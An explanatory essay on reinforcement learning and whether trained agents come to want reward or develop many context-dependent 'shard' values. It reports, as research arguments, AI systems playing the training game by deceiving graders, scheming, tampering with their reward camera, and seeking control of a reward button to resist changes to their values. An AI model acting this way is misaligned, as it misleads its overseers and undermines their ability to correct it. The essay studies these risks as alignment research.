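# Do trained agents have one goal or many context-dependent values?

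## What reward does in training, and what is meant by a value

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, some process rates the result with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the machine so that highly rated behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers have used the method to train programs that play chess and Go, robots that handle objects, and, more recently, the language models behind chatbots. The method does not specify what the machine will want after training, if it wants anything.

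Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 each time it drops a piece of trash into a bin, and after long training it cleans well. Its goal may now be clean rooms, in which case it would go on cleaning if the rewards stopped. Its goal may instead be the reward itself, in which case it would leave the trash where it lies if it found another way to increase the reward. Or it may have different goals in different rooms: a clear floor in the kitchen, a full battery in the hallway, and no collisions with people in the office. These robots could behave almost identically in training, but they would behave differently somewhere new.

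### Agent, policy, reward, return, grader

*Introduction*, the opening chapter of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes a policy as a mapping from the situations an agent perceives to the actions it takes. The policy alone is enough to determine how the agent behaves. The agent is the learner and decision maker, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each step the agent receives a description of the current state and picks an action, and one step later it receives a reward, which is a single number.

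Training algorithms are usually designed to increase the return, the sum of rewards from now until the end of the task. Many systems shrink later rewards by a discount factor for each step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, calculates that with a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. With a factor of 0, only the next reward counts.

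Someone has to build the process that produces the reward, called the grader here. It could be a sensor in the bin, a set of software tests, a human rater or another trained model. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a later chapter of the same textbook, Sutton and Barto place this computation outside the agent, even when it physically happens inside the robot's body, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. This is a mathematical convention, and a real robot may well be able to reach its own bin sensor.

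### One update, worked through

The simplest family of training rules, the policy-gradient methods, adjusts the policy directly. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, names REINFORCE as the most fundamental member that learns from sampled episodes. After the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ and collected return $G$, the rule changes the network's weights $\theta$ like this:

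$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$, and $\alpha$ is a step size. The gradient at the right-hand end is the direction to change the weights to make the action just taken more probable. The return multiplies this change, so a large positive return produces a large change, a return of zero produces none, and a negative return makes the action less probable.

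This rule does climb expected reward. For a single choice, expected reward is $J = \sum_a \pi(a) R(a)$, and since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$,

$$\nabla J = \sum_a R(a) \nabla \pi(a) = \sum_a \pi(a)\, R(a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a).$$

The last expression is an average over actions that the policy itself takes, so one sampled action gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The reward multiplies a change to the network's weights. The rule does not feed the reward to the policy as an input or write a description of reward into the weights.

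Suppose the robot faces a can and has two actions, pick it up or drive on. The network gives each action a score, called a logit, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns scores into probabilities. Both logits start at 0, so each action has probability 0.50. The robot picks up the can and receives a reward of 1. For the action taken, the gradient with respect to its logit is one minus its probability, or 0.5; for the other action it is −0.5. With a step size of 0.5, the first logit moves by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the second by −0.25. The new probability of picking up the can is

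$$\frac{e^{0.25}}{e^{0.25} + e^{-0.25}} \approx 0.62.$$

A second identical round raises the probability to about 0.71. If the first reward had been 0, the probability would have stayed at 0.50, and a first reward of −3 would have lowered it to about 0.18.

Engineers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average of recent rewards, from each reward before multiplying. A robot that earns 1 every time then stops changing, because 1 is no better than usual. Adding 1,000 to every reward also makes no difference once the baseline has risen by the same amount. So the size of a reward alone doesn't measure how good an outcome is. Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used successor to REINFORCE, also weakens the update once an action's probability has moved past a set threshold, which keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

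The worked example simplifies by treating the two logits as independent numbers. In a real network, the same weights affect behavior in many states, so a reward earned in the kitchen also changes what the robot does in the hallway. The reward alone does not determine how far this change spreads or which similarities between states it follows. Those also depend on what the network already computes and which situations it has met. Much of the disagreement about what trained agents value is about how these changes spread.

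### Policies that act and agents that search

The robot so far is model-free, meaning that it learns from what happens to it, without a model that predicts what its actions will lead to. Sutton and Barto contrast this with model-based methods, in which the agent plans by considering possible future situations before it experiences them. An agent can use its model to generate imaginary experience and train on that, which still yields a policy shaped by past updates. Alternatively, it can use the model to search at the moment of choice, predicting the total reward from each course of action and taking the one with the highest total.

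An agent that searches in this second way uses predicted reward in every decision. If its model comes to predict that the bin in the hall gives a reward of 5, it heads for the hall at once. The model-free robot has to go there and collect the reward before its policy changes. The searching agent can fairly be said to pursue reward, or at least its own prediction of reward, because its designers built it to. The same conclusion doesn't follow for a policy network trained by the update above.

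The line between the two is blurry. Q-learning, another common method, is model-free but still chooses by predicted reward: it estimates the return for each action and typically picks the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient training often uses a second network to estimate returns, but that network helps update the policy and isn't needed when the agent acts. A policy may also contain a search process, since a network could learn to plan without anyone designing it to. What it would then plan towards is disputed.

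### How a language model meets reward

Language models go through a long stage of training without reward, called pretraining. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text from the tokens before it, with the actual next token serving as the correct answer. The trained model can then continue a recipe, a quarrel or a physics paper.

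Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, often with reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) identifies the policy with the model itself, the state with the text so far, and the action with the next token. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), developers first use human-annotated data to train a reward model to imitate people's evaluations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the loop that follows: the language model writes completions, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm takes gradient steps on the scores. The reward is therefore a prediction of what people would have approved of.

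For other tasks the grader can check an answer directly. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) studies models that must find a path through a network of nodes, and compares a reward for a correct finished path with rewards and penalties along the way. In its policy-gradient loss, one number for the whole path multiplies the log-probability of every token in it, so a wasted step in a successful answer gets the same reward weight as the step that solved the problem. The loss also penalises drift from the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

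A language model has already learned a great deal before it receives its first reward, whereas a cleaning robot may start from random weights. Reward can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. The text it learned from also discusses rewards, graders and tests, so the idea of pleasing a grader is available to it from the start. This matters for the argument over whether agents come to want reward.

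### Values, utility functions and coherence

In reinforcement learning textbooks, the value of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state onwards. The debate about what agents want needs a different sense of the word, in which a value is a learned influence that steers an agent's decisions towards or away from something. Such an influence need not be active all the time. For example, a robot could have an influence towards picking up cans that operates only in kitchens. Shard theory, one of the positions in the debate, calls such influences shards.

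The context of a choice is the situation or task in which the agent makes it. Moving a can from the kitchen to the office, with the instruction unchanged, changes the context. Replacing the can with a bottle changes the robot's options, and rephrasing the instruction changes its wording.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that such a function exists, for choices among gambles as well as certainties, whenever an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms: it can compare any two options, its preferences do not run in circles, mixing both options with the same third one does not reverse its choice, and no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, stress that one can stretch or shift the whole scale and still represent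 the same preferences. An agent is coherent if one utility function can represent its choices. A robot that prefers the kitchen to the office, the office to the hall, and the hall to the kitchen is not coherent.

One utility function may still give weight to many different things. The textbook's can-collecting robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. Suppose the battery is low, and a search would bring in two cans on average if the battery lasted. If the chance of it lasting is 90 per cent, the expected reward on the next step is 2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.5 for searching and 0 for going back to recharge. If the chance is 50 per cent, the expected reward for searching is −0.5. An agent that looked one step ahead would search in the first case and recharge in the second. Both choices follow from the same weighting, in which one rescue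 cancels out three cans, though an observer might conclude that the agent has two values that take turns.

So we can't tell whether an agent has one goal by counting the things it cares about. If its exchange rate between those things changes with the context while the consequences stay the same, that would count against a single utility function. For example, a robot might risk a breakdown for one can in the kitchen but refuse the same risk for ten cans in the office.

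Whether an agent has one goal or many can depend on how outcomes are described. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) considers a rat in a maze that prefers routes to food when hungry and routes to water when thirsty. It treats the rat's goal as its current set of preferences, so the goal changes with the rat's condition. The same behaviour also fits a single, unchanging utility function over outcomes such as "food while hungry" and "water while thirsty". That seems reasonable for a rat, but if the description of an outcome may include any feature of its context, every pattern of behaviour fits some utility function, and requiring coherence rules out no behaviour. A useful test has to specify beforehand which outcomes count as the same.

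### Four claims that often run together

When people say that a trained agent "maximises reward", they may mean any of these:

1. Reward is the agent's goal by definition.
2. Training makes the agent want reward.
3. A trained agent has one goal of some kind.
4. The training objective determines which goal that is.

Sutton and Barto's textbook defines the agent's "sole objective" as collecting as much reward as it can over time. Its chapter on decision processes adds the reward hypothesis, which says that maximising expected cumulative reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this among the assumptions it proposes relaxing. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out to specify what goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold. According to Abel and Ho, the result is that preferences over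 policies must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth about time.

Abel and others proved in 2021 that some goals cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current state and action. For example, a robot visits two rooms in turn and sorts glass into a blue or a green bin. Its owner will accept blue in both rooms or green in both, but no mixture. Blue-blue beats blue-green only if blue earns more reward than green in the second room, while green-green beats green-blue only if green earns more than blue in that same room. No assignment of rewards meets both conditions unless the robot's state also records which bin it used in the first room.

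These results concern which goals a designer can write down as a reward. Even if the hypothesis had turned out true without exception, we would be no more certain what the cleaning robot wants. The claim that training makes an agent want reward is about what the trained network contains, and researchers dispute it. One can at least imagine testing it by offering the robot a choice between a reward with the trash left on the floor and a clean floor with no reward, and seeing which it reliably takes.

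A robot might turn down the bare reward and still have a single goal. Suppose every piece of trash in training was red, so that collecting red objects earned exactly as much reward as collecting trash. A robot that valued red objects above all else would then have a perfect training record, but its one goal would be the wrong one from its designers' point of view. A training objective might also reliably produce the same collection of values, each tied to particular rooms. The objective would then determine what the robot values, even though the robot has no single goal. To find out how much the objective determines, one could train several robots on the same reward while varying the rooms, the colour of the trash and the starting weights, then compare what they go after in a building none of them has seen.

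## The view that a trained agent comes to want reward

The idea that trained agents want reward developed from the reward hypothesis in Sutton and Barto's textbook. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton went further and proposed that the pursuit of reward could by itself produce perception, memory, language and the other abilities associated with intelligence. One of their examples is a kitchen robot that earns reward only for cleanliness. To earn much reward in a busy household, the robot would have to tell clean plates from dirty ones, remember where things go, and perhaps persuade small children to make less mess.

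Such a robot might still care about clean plates and not about reward. Reward could be enough to build all of its abilities without becoming something it wants. Showing that the robot would come to want reward requires a further argument about which motives do best in training.

### Graders make mistakes

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra bases an argument for this view on graders' errors. She imagines a company that trains a single large model, Alex. Alex first learns to predict what happens next in many situations, then goes through reinforcement learning on a wide range of difficult tasks, with people supplying much of the reward. Cotra assumes that Alex ends up able to do scientific research on its own. She infers that it would also understand that it is a machine learning model rated by people,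 and what those people tend to get wrong. She compares Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks.

Raters who hold a false belief may reward a model for hiding the truth. If the Catholic Church of the 1400s had trained Alex, for example, Alex would have earned more reward by hiding a discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun than by reporting it. Cotra expects today's raters to have similar blind spots. People also overrate quick fixes and pay too little attention to rare disasters, so a model can raise its score by improving what they notice at the expense of what they don't.

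Suppose an answer earns 1 if the grader approves of it and 0 otherwise, and the grader prefers a false answer in 2% of tasks. A model that knows the truth and always tells it earns 0.98 on average, while a model that gives whichever answer the grader will prefer earns 1. Better graders narrow this gap, but even if the grader never preferred a false answer, the two models would only tie. Cotra calls the second model's strategy "playing the training game". She expects the usual remedies, such as more careful raters and penalties for lies that people catch, to change which answers earn the most reward without making honesty the better strategy.

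Cotra's argument is about behaviour, and she treats motive separately. Alex might want reward for its own sake, or it might have a jumble of goals left over from training, much as humans ended up wanting companionship, money and prestige although natural selection favoured genetic fitness. She adds that even a model that sincerely wanted to help people would have had to act as if it were maximising reward, because otherwise training would have pushed it away from that goal or from acting on it. If Cotra is right, a model that tracks its grader perfectly must use predictions of reward when it acts, but it could use them to pursue almost any goal.

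### One goal for every task

Another argument is that training favours goals that are useful in every task. If a model trains on mazes, sonnets and computer code, a habit of turning left at dead ends can earn reinforcement only in mazes, while a tendency to work out what the grader will reward and do it can earn reinforcement in all three. With a hundred equally common kinds of task, the general tendency could contribute to a hundred times as many rewarded attempts as a habit tied to one of them. Many training methods also favour simpler solutions, and one mechanism that works in every task may be simpler than a hundred separate ones.

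But many other goals are as general as seeking reward. "Follow the instructions" and "finish the job" also apply to mazes, sonnets and code. Broad training is a reason to expect general goals over local habits, but not to expect reward-seeking in particular. Grader error could be a reason to expect that, because a model that follows instructions loses reward wherever the grader fails to reward doing so. The case for reward-seeking therefore needs both arguments, and its strength depends on how often graders err in ways the model can predict.

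### Goals close to reward

Even if both arguments succeed, a trained agent might come to want something closely related to reward instead. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay by Alex Mallen published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in January 2026, describes a family of such motivations. Each aims either to keep its own influence over the model's future behaviour or at a close cause of that influence. Reward is one such cause, because it determines which tendencies the training algorithm strengthens.

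The classic reward-seeker wants a high reward on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. Another kind of agent wants a high return on its current action, and many algorithms reinforce an action in proportion to that return. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and an agent can get a reward of 1 now or 1.05 on the next step. The returns are 1 and 0.945, so the agent that wants a high return on its current action takes the first reward. The classic reward-seeker waits for the second if it cares about the undiscounted total for the episode. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action then has the same return as the whole episode, so the two agents behave identically throughout training.

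The influence-seeker is a more distant variant of the reward-seeker. It wants to be selected, meaning that it wants to keep influencing what the model does after developers deploy it. Suppose a model finds a bug that lets it set its own reward to the maximum, but developers will withdraw any model that exploits the bug. A classic reward-seeker would exploit it anyway, while an influence-seeker would leave it alone and accept less reward.

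Mallen compares these agents with two others that could score just as well. One is a schemer, which pursues influence only as a means to some further end. It needs an extra piece of reasoning, roughly "seek selection only while this serves my real goal". The condition for stopping has no use during training, so it might disappear. The other agent has a mix of narrower motives that together produce high-scoring behaviour, which is close to what shard theory proposes. Which of these emerges depends on which motives are easier to learn. Mallen considers it far from certain that training will produce any fitness-seeker.

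Agents with different goals can earn the same reward on every training task and then behave differently when somebody finds a bug. This complicates the question of how much a training objective determines. Even the phrase "wants reward" describes several different goals.

### An agent that tests where its reward comes from

Another argument for the same view concerns what an agent that chooses its actions by predicted reward would learn about the source of that reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make this argument for an idealised agent in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the set-up with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which truthfully measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number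 from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent isn't given a model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the number.

Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has observed. The box hypothesis is that its reward equals the number on the box, and the camera hypothesis is that its reward equals the number the camera reads. The two make identical predictions as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, however much experience the agent collects.

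The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box reads 0.4, the box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. When the agent receives 1, it learns that covering the camera yields more reward than improving the world. The designers meant the number to convey information about the world, but the agent has ended up pursuing the number itself. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the hypothesis that what counts is the sending of the reward, because any reward the agent observes has been sent by something.

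The test can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks the camera hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose it gives the hypothesis a 1 per cent chance and has 10,000 steps left, with the box stuck at 0.4. If the hypothesis is true, the card adds 0.6 at each step, or 6,000 in total. The expected gain from the test is about 0.01 × 6,000 = 60 units of reward, so the agent should run it unless doing so would lose more reward than that.

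The argument depends on several conditions. The agent has to think of both hypotheses, and it must not start out overwhelmingly confident in the box hypothesis. It has to look far enough ahead for a test to be worthwhile, which is why Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sighted agents as a possible remedy. It also has to be able to affect the camera, and people must fail to stop it once it starts covering the lens. These conditions seem plausible for a very capable agent acting in the real world, but much less so for a program that can only make chess moves.

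The most important requirement, which comes before the others, is that the agent chooses its actions by predicted reward. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen includes this in his description of reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns how its actions lead to rewards and then picks actions to maximise them. That description holds for agents built to search, but applying it to a network trained by policy gradients assumes the point in dispute.

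### Turner's objections

Alex Turner disputed that assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He had still believed that agents try to maximise reward when he finished his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning. The essay argues against the claim that deep reinforcement learning will produce "reward optimizers", agents that reliably choose getting reward with the task left undone over getting the task done without reward. Turner accepts that capable agents may come to care about reward a little, as many people care about pleasure. In a note added in 2023, he limited the essay to policy-gradient methods without a built-in model of the world.

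Turner imagines someone pressing a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. Just before each press, the robot's network was processing information about the trash, the floor and the bin, so the update strengthens the computations that led the robot to put the trash in. The robot may later learn that the button causes these updates, but Turner sees no reason why it would then seize the button, because it has no history of acting in order to cause updates.

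This account fits the policy-gradient update rule, though Turner corrected one detail later that year. He had written that reward reinforces computations that already exist, but an update can also build new ones. The bigger limitation is that what reward reinforces depends on what the network was computing when the reward arrived. In Turner's example, a person eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be. Reinforcement strengthens that thought too, and the person becomes more of a reward-seeker. The mechanism therefore explains why an agent doesn't automatically come to want reward, and also how it could.

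He also considers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, and replies that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot meets only red trash in training, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects, so an agent that wants reward would score no higher than one that wants to reach red objects.

The argument holds if reward perfectly matches success at the task. In the comments on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, doubted that it ever does. He argued that if a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task, and gradient descent will come to favour the first policy. Lukas Finnveden applied this to human feedback, arguing that a model can almost always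 do slightly better by working out which action its rater will score highest. Cotra's argument is the same, and it does show why training would favour seeking reward over trying to complete the task.

It is less clear how much a broken tie matters. In the example with $e = 0.02$, the honest model loses reward in one task out of fifty. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied to Finnveden that other pressures in training, such as penalties that favour simple solutions, could lead to a policy that earns slightly less reward. The result would then depend on how large and how regular the errors are, and on whether the model ever tries to exploit them. None of the commenters estimated these factors, and the answer probably differs between training runs.

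Turner's best-known objection is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured organisms that left many copies of their genes, but it did not produce organisms that care above all about copying their genes. People use contraception, for example. Selecting for something therefore doesn't imply that the resulting agent wants it. Even Christiano thought this a much stronger argument than the observation that people don't simply chase reward in their own lifetimes, and Cotra uses the same comparison when she discusses motives other than reward.

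The comparison with evolution refutes the inference that agents come to want whatever they were selected for, since one counterexample is enough, but it is weaker as a forecast about AI. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour thoughts about spreading their genes. A trained model may well have a concept of reward. If it does, it matters how directly the model can act on that concept, and the comparison doesn't help settle that.

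Some theorems in reinforcement learning guarantee that an agent will learn the policy that earns the most reward. In value iteration, for example, the algorithm keeps a table of each state's value and repeatedly updates it using the values of neighbouring states. If a drug on the other side of the world gives an enormous reward, that value eventually spreads back to the agent's current state, and the agent sets off to get the drug. Turner objects that these theorems assume an agent that explores everything, which no sensible agent does. Byrnes pointed out that perfect exploration would include dropping an anvil on your own head. He added that an agent that comes to want finished tasks early on, and can foresee how further exploration would change it, could avoid experiences that would teach it to want reward instead.

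Turner is right that the theorems don't settle the matter. But a trained agent may still come to want reward without a guarantee that it will, and much of the exploration that leads towards reward-seeking is easy and carries little risk. For example, if a language model produces a few flattering answers among many others and raters prefer them, the update makes flattery more likely. The model doesn't have to do anything as drastic as breaking into a server. Developers can also train agents in simulations, where a fatal mistake only ends one episode.

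Finally, Turner argues that an agent with other values has a reason to avoid the reward button. A robot that wants trash in bins can predict that pressing the button would make it want to press buttons instead, leaving the trash on the floor. So it avoids the button, as people who love their families avoid heroin. One commenter objected that an agent able to foresee such changes in itself could also foresee the reward, and would pursue it. Turner replied that people recognised vices as self-reinforcing habits long before anyone knew about reward circuits in the brain.

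I find no flaw in the reasoning, but it applies only to an agent that already has other values and can foresee how training will change them.

It also barely addresses reward as a means to other goals. The same robot has a good reason to score well in training, because low scores would change its values too. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, said that an AI would probably want control of the button to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. He classed this as seeking power rather than reward, but the two could look much the same to someone guarding the button.

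### Planners, and models that have read about reward

Some systems do use reward to choose their actions. AIXI, a mathematical ideal devised by Cohen's co-author Marcus Hutter, considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner accepts that AIXI would take over its own reward signal, but he denies that real training produces systems that approach AIXI as they improve.

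AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, is a harder case because it is a real system. It searches through possible moves, uses a trained network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and picks moves that lead to good ones. Turner's critics point out that with enough search it would reach the end of every line of play, where the result of the game is the reward, so the network only saves time. Turner answers that in practice AlphaZero's choices depend heavily on the network, which may have learned to favour things that went along with reward, such as winning or capturing pieces. AlphaZero's model contains a board and the rules, and in that model a win and a reward are the same event. The program can't represent altering the score while losing the game, so its play can't settle the disagreement by showing whether it would choose the reward or the win.

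Policy-gradient training can also produce a policy that responds to reward as it acts. If only the left of two levers pays out, a network without memory learns to pull the left one. If the payout then moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left until further training slowly changes its weights. A network that has a memory, receives its past rewards as input, and is trained through many such switches can learn to change levers after a few empty pulls, even with its weights frozen. The cleaning robot's policy, by contrast, never received reward as an input. This example undercuts any general claim that policy-gradient methods cannot produce reward-seeking behaviour, although the task offers no goal to pursue other than the payout.

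In 2022 Turner thought that reward could become an agent's main goal only if it took hold early in reinforcement learning, before other values formed, and that an agent so early in training would know nothing about reward. He said such an agent might as well think "putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue" as "putting trash away will lead to reward". He had not foreseen the problem that language models raised for this argument, which is that a pretrained model has read about reward, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins. By 2025 he had withdrawn the argument and accepted that reinforcement learning from human feedback may well strengthen thoughts about reward. He also came to think that a model could learn the stereotype of a clever AI that always seeks reward, and then act it out.

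The concession most weakens the parts of his case that relied on an agent's ignorance. The robot with the button had no reward-directed thoughts for an update to strengthen, but a language model may have them from the start. The evolutionary analogy is weaker for the same reason. The argument about resisting the button now needs evidence that other values form before a desire for reward does, which nobody can assume for a model that already has thousands of concepts when it receives its first reward.

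Turner's claim that reward is not by definition an agent's goal is unaffected, and so is his account of how an update works. High reward in training still cannot by itself show which of the things that came with it an agent has come to want. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not turn models into reward optimizers on its own, but he now bases that prediction more on experiments than on the order in which an agent learns things.

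## The view that training builds many context-dependent values

Shard theory is an attempt to explain what a trained agent wants if training does not reliably make it want reward. In the essay series *Shard Theory*, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) proposed that reinforcement builds many separate influences on an agent's decisions, each tied to the kinds of situation in which it helped bring about reward.

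AXRP (2023), a podcast on alignment research, described the theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. A child's brain changes from moment to moment in response to pleasures and pains, which is closer than natural selection to the way a training update changes a network. The comparison includes natural selection only as the process that produced the brain's reward circuits.

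### The baby and the juice

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner start from three assumptions about the brain. The first is that the cortex, where most learning takes place, begins more or less random, so a baby is born with no concept of juice. The second is that the brain learns to predict its own sensory input, much as a language model learns to predict text. The third is that the brain also does reinforcement learning. Simple inborn circuits respond to events such as sugar on the tongue, and when they fire, the brain strengthens the thoughts and movements that led to the event. The heritability of many human traits is an obvious problem for the first assumption.

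Suppose a baby waves its arms, happens to grab a pouch of juice and gets some into its mouth. The sugar sets off a reward circuit. In *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022), David Udell suggests that such a crude circuit might assign credit by strengthening all the computations that ran in the last 30 seconds, except those that were already running just before. These would include the computation that moved the hand towards the pouch, but also some useless ones, such as one that made the foot twitch. Over many repetitions, the computation behind the grab keeps getting stronger because it leads to juice, while the one behind the twitch gains little.

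At this point the baby has only a reflex to reach for a pouch in front of it, and does nothing about juice otherwise. Other habits then form around the reflex. Udell, who tells the story with a red lollipop, imagines that crying sometimes brings the lollipop close enough to trigger the reaching. Reward then strengthens the crying too, and the two habits combine into a longer routine that works in more situations.

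Meanwhile the baby is learning to predict what it will see, and it builds a model of its surroundings in which the juice still exists behind the baby's back. Turning round now leads to sugar, so reward strengthens turning round. Later the child can plan. It imagines walking to the kitchen and predicts that it will find a pouch in the fridge, and the influence that once moved its hand now makes it more likely to choose that plan over others. On this account, the child learns to plan late, and it uses planning to get things it already went after.

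The child ends up wanting juice rather than activity in its reward circuit, because the thoughts that came before the reward were mostly about juice. It may never form a concept of the circuit. Less basic values could grow in the same way. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre CHAI, where Turner was then a postdoc, describes someone whose reward circuit fires when a friend smiles. The reward reinforces earlier thoughts, such as deciding to see the friend or to tell a joke, and over time this builds an influence in favour of friendship.

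### What a shard is and when it acts

Pope and Turner use the word "shard" for an influence on decisions that past reinforcement built and that certain contexts activate. The context includes the agent's thoughts as well as its surroundings, so remembering the juice may be enough to activate the juice shard. A shard is active when it affects which action or plan the agent selects. An inactive shard remains in the network's connections, just as a person's fear of spiders persists when there are no spiders around.

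Some shards are very simple. Udell counts a circuit that makes an agent reach for visible red disks as a shard, while an adult's larger shards can use a detailed picture of the world. Most shards are therefore not small agents with their own beliefs and plans, so the theory differs from models that treat a mind as a committee of rational agents.

When several shards are active, shard theorists describe them as bidding for plans. They mean that the agent thinks of a plan and predicts its results, and each active shard makes the plan more or less likely depending on those results. A walk with a friend to a juice stall would get support from two shards, so it would tend to beat a plan supported by only one. Beyond that, the theory doesn't specify how bids combine. The influences might add up, the strongest might take over, or any one shard might be able to block a plan. The same shards would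 produce quite different agents under each rule.

### A robot with two shards

Adding up is the easiest rule to work with, and it is enough to show how an agent with shards differs from one with a fixed ranking of outcomes. Give the cleaning robot one shard for putting trash in bins and another for keeping its battery charged. In training, most of its rewards for trash came in the kitchen, and most of its rewards for charging came in the hallway, where the dock is. The score of an option is

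$$S = w_{\text{trash}} \times (\text{pieces binned}) + w_{\text{charge}} \times (\text{units of charge left}).$$

In the kitchen, the robot's weights are 3 for trash and 1 for charge, and in the hallway they are 1 for trash and 3 for charge. The robot has to pick one of two jobs for the afternoon, and each job has the same results whichever room the robot is in when it chooses.

| Where the robot chooses | Job A: 2 pieces, 1 unit | Job B: 1 piece, 2 units | Choice |
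|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 3×2 + 1×1 = 7 | 3×1 + 1×2 = 5 | A |
| Hallway | 1×2 + 3×1 = 5 | 1×1 + 3×2 = 7 | B |

A robot with a fixed ranking of these results might prefer either job, but it would prefer the same one in both rooms.

Often an observer could not tell the two robots apart. If she only watched the kitchen, she would see the robot always take job A, but any robot that consistently weights trash more than charge would do the same. If a job binned three pieces and left three units, both robots would take it in either room, because it is better in both respects. If a job chosen in the hallway had different results, for example because the drive was longer, a single ranking might explain the switch. To tell the robots apart, the observer has to offer a choice where the two shards favour different jobs, and change only the room while keeping the results the same. She also has to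 count each job as the same outcome in both rooms.

If the robot can plan, there is another way to tell whether its weights are fixed. Suppose it is in the kitchen and can either choose a job now, which uses one unit of charge, or wait and choose in the hallway, which uses none. A robot with fixed weights of 3 and 1 waits, picks job A in the hallway and scores 7. The robot with two shards can predict that it would pick job B in the hallway, which scores only 5 by its kitchen weights. Choosing job A immediately would leave two pieces binned and no charge, which scores 6, so it chooses early. A robot with a fixed ranking has no reason to use charge this way.

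Udell describes people who do something similar. A drinker may stay away from the pub while sober, then binge once inside. Udell also imagines a student who turns down a prestigious law school because she fears it would make her more selfish. The school would activate a selfish shard, and success there would keep reinforcing it. A separate dispute is whether an agent with this much foresight would keep its competing weights or merge them into one consistent set.

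### Training an agent to value diamonds

Human brains and childhoods differ from artificial networks and their training, so the theory needs a separate argument that AI systems would also develop shards. Turner's most detailed attempt at one is *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). Researchers have long used the problem of building a diamond-making AI as a test case because it avoids the question of what people value. For the same reason, Turner allows the AI in his story to kill everyone, provided it then makes a lot of diamonds. He says he made up the details and expects many of them to be wrong.

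A large network first learns to predict images and other data, and so acquires a concept of diamonds. It then learns to imitate people in simulations, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Next, the trainers use a policy-gradient method to reward the agent for going near a diamond. Since the network already represents diamonds, a fairly small change to its weights can give it the rule "if a diamond is nearby, approach it".

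The rule "approach anything shiny" would earn the same reward as "approach diamonds", so the trainers vary the scene. They penalise the agent for approaching a sapphire, five chairs, or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. Turner assumes that the agent doesn't yet know it is in training, so it can't want shiny objects while pretending to want diamonds. The updates therefore change whatever is really driving its behaviour.

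The tasks then become harder, with chess games and real mazes, and each success ends with a diamond nearby and a reward. Every task strengthens the diamond shard, while only mazes strengthen a maze-solving shard. Others use the same argument from broad training to predict reward-seeking instead. The trainers also offer the agent gambles so that it comes to want more diamonds rather than settle for a few. It can take two diamonds for certain, which earns a negative reward, or a 50 per cent chance of five, which earns a positive one. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so these rewards favour influences that respond to the expected number of diamonds.

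The finished agent also values other things. Turner expects a shard for power, because having more options helps with most tasks, and shards for playing and winning games. He also expects weak shards for human approval and for reward, active mainly in situations where each was once useful. Even the diamond shard has parts that can conflict. When diamonds are close by, an influence towards looking at them might lead the agent to pass up a chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. Turner later added a note that he was not trying to build an agent that maximises diamonds, which he considers extremely hard and unnatural.

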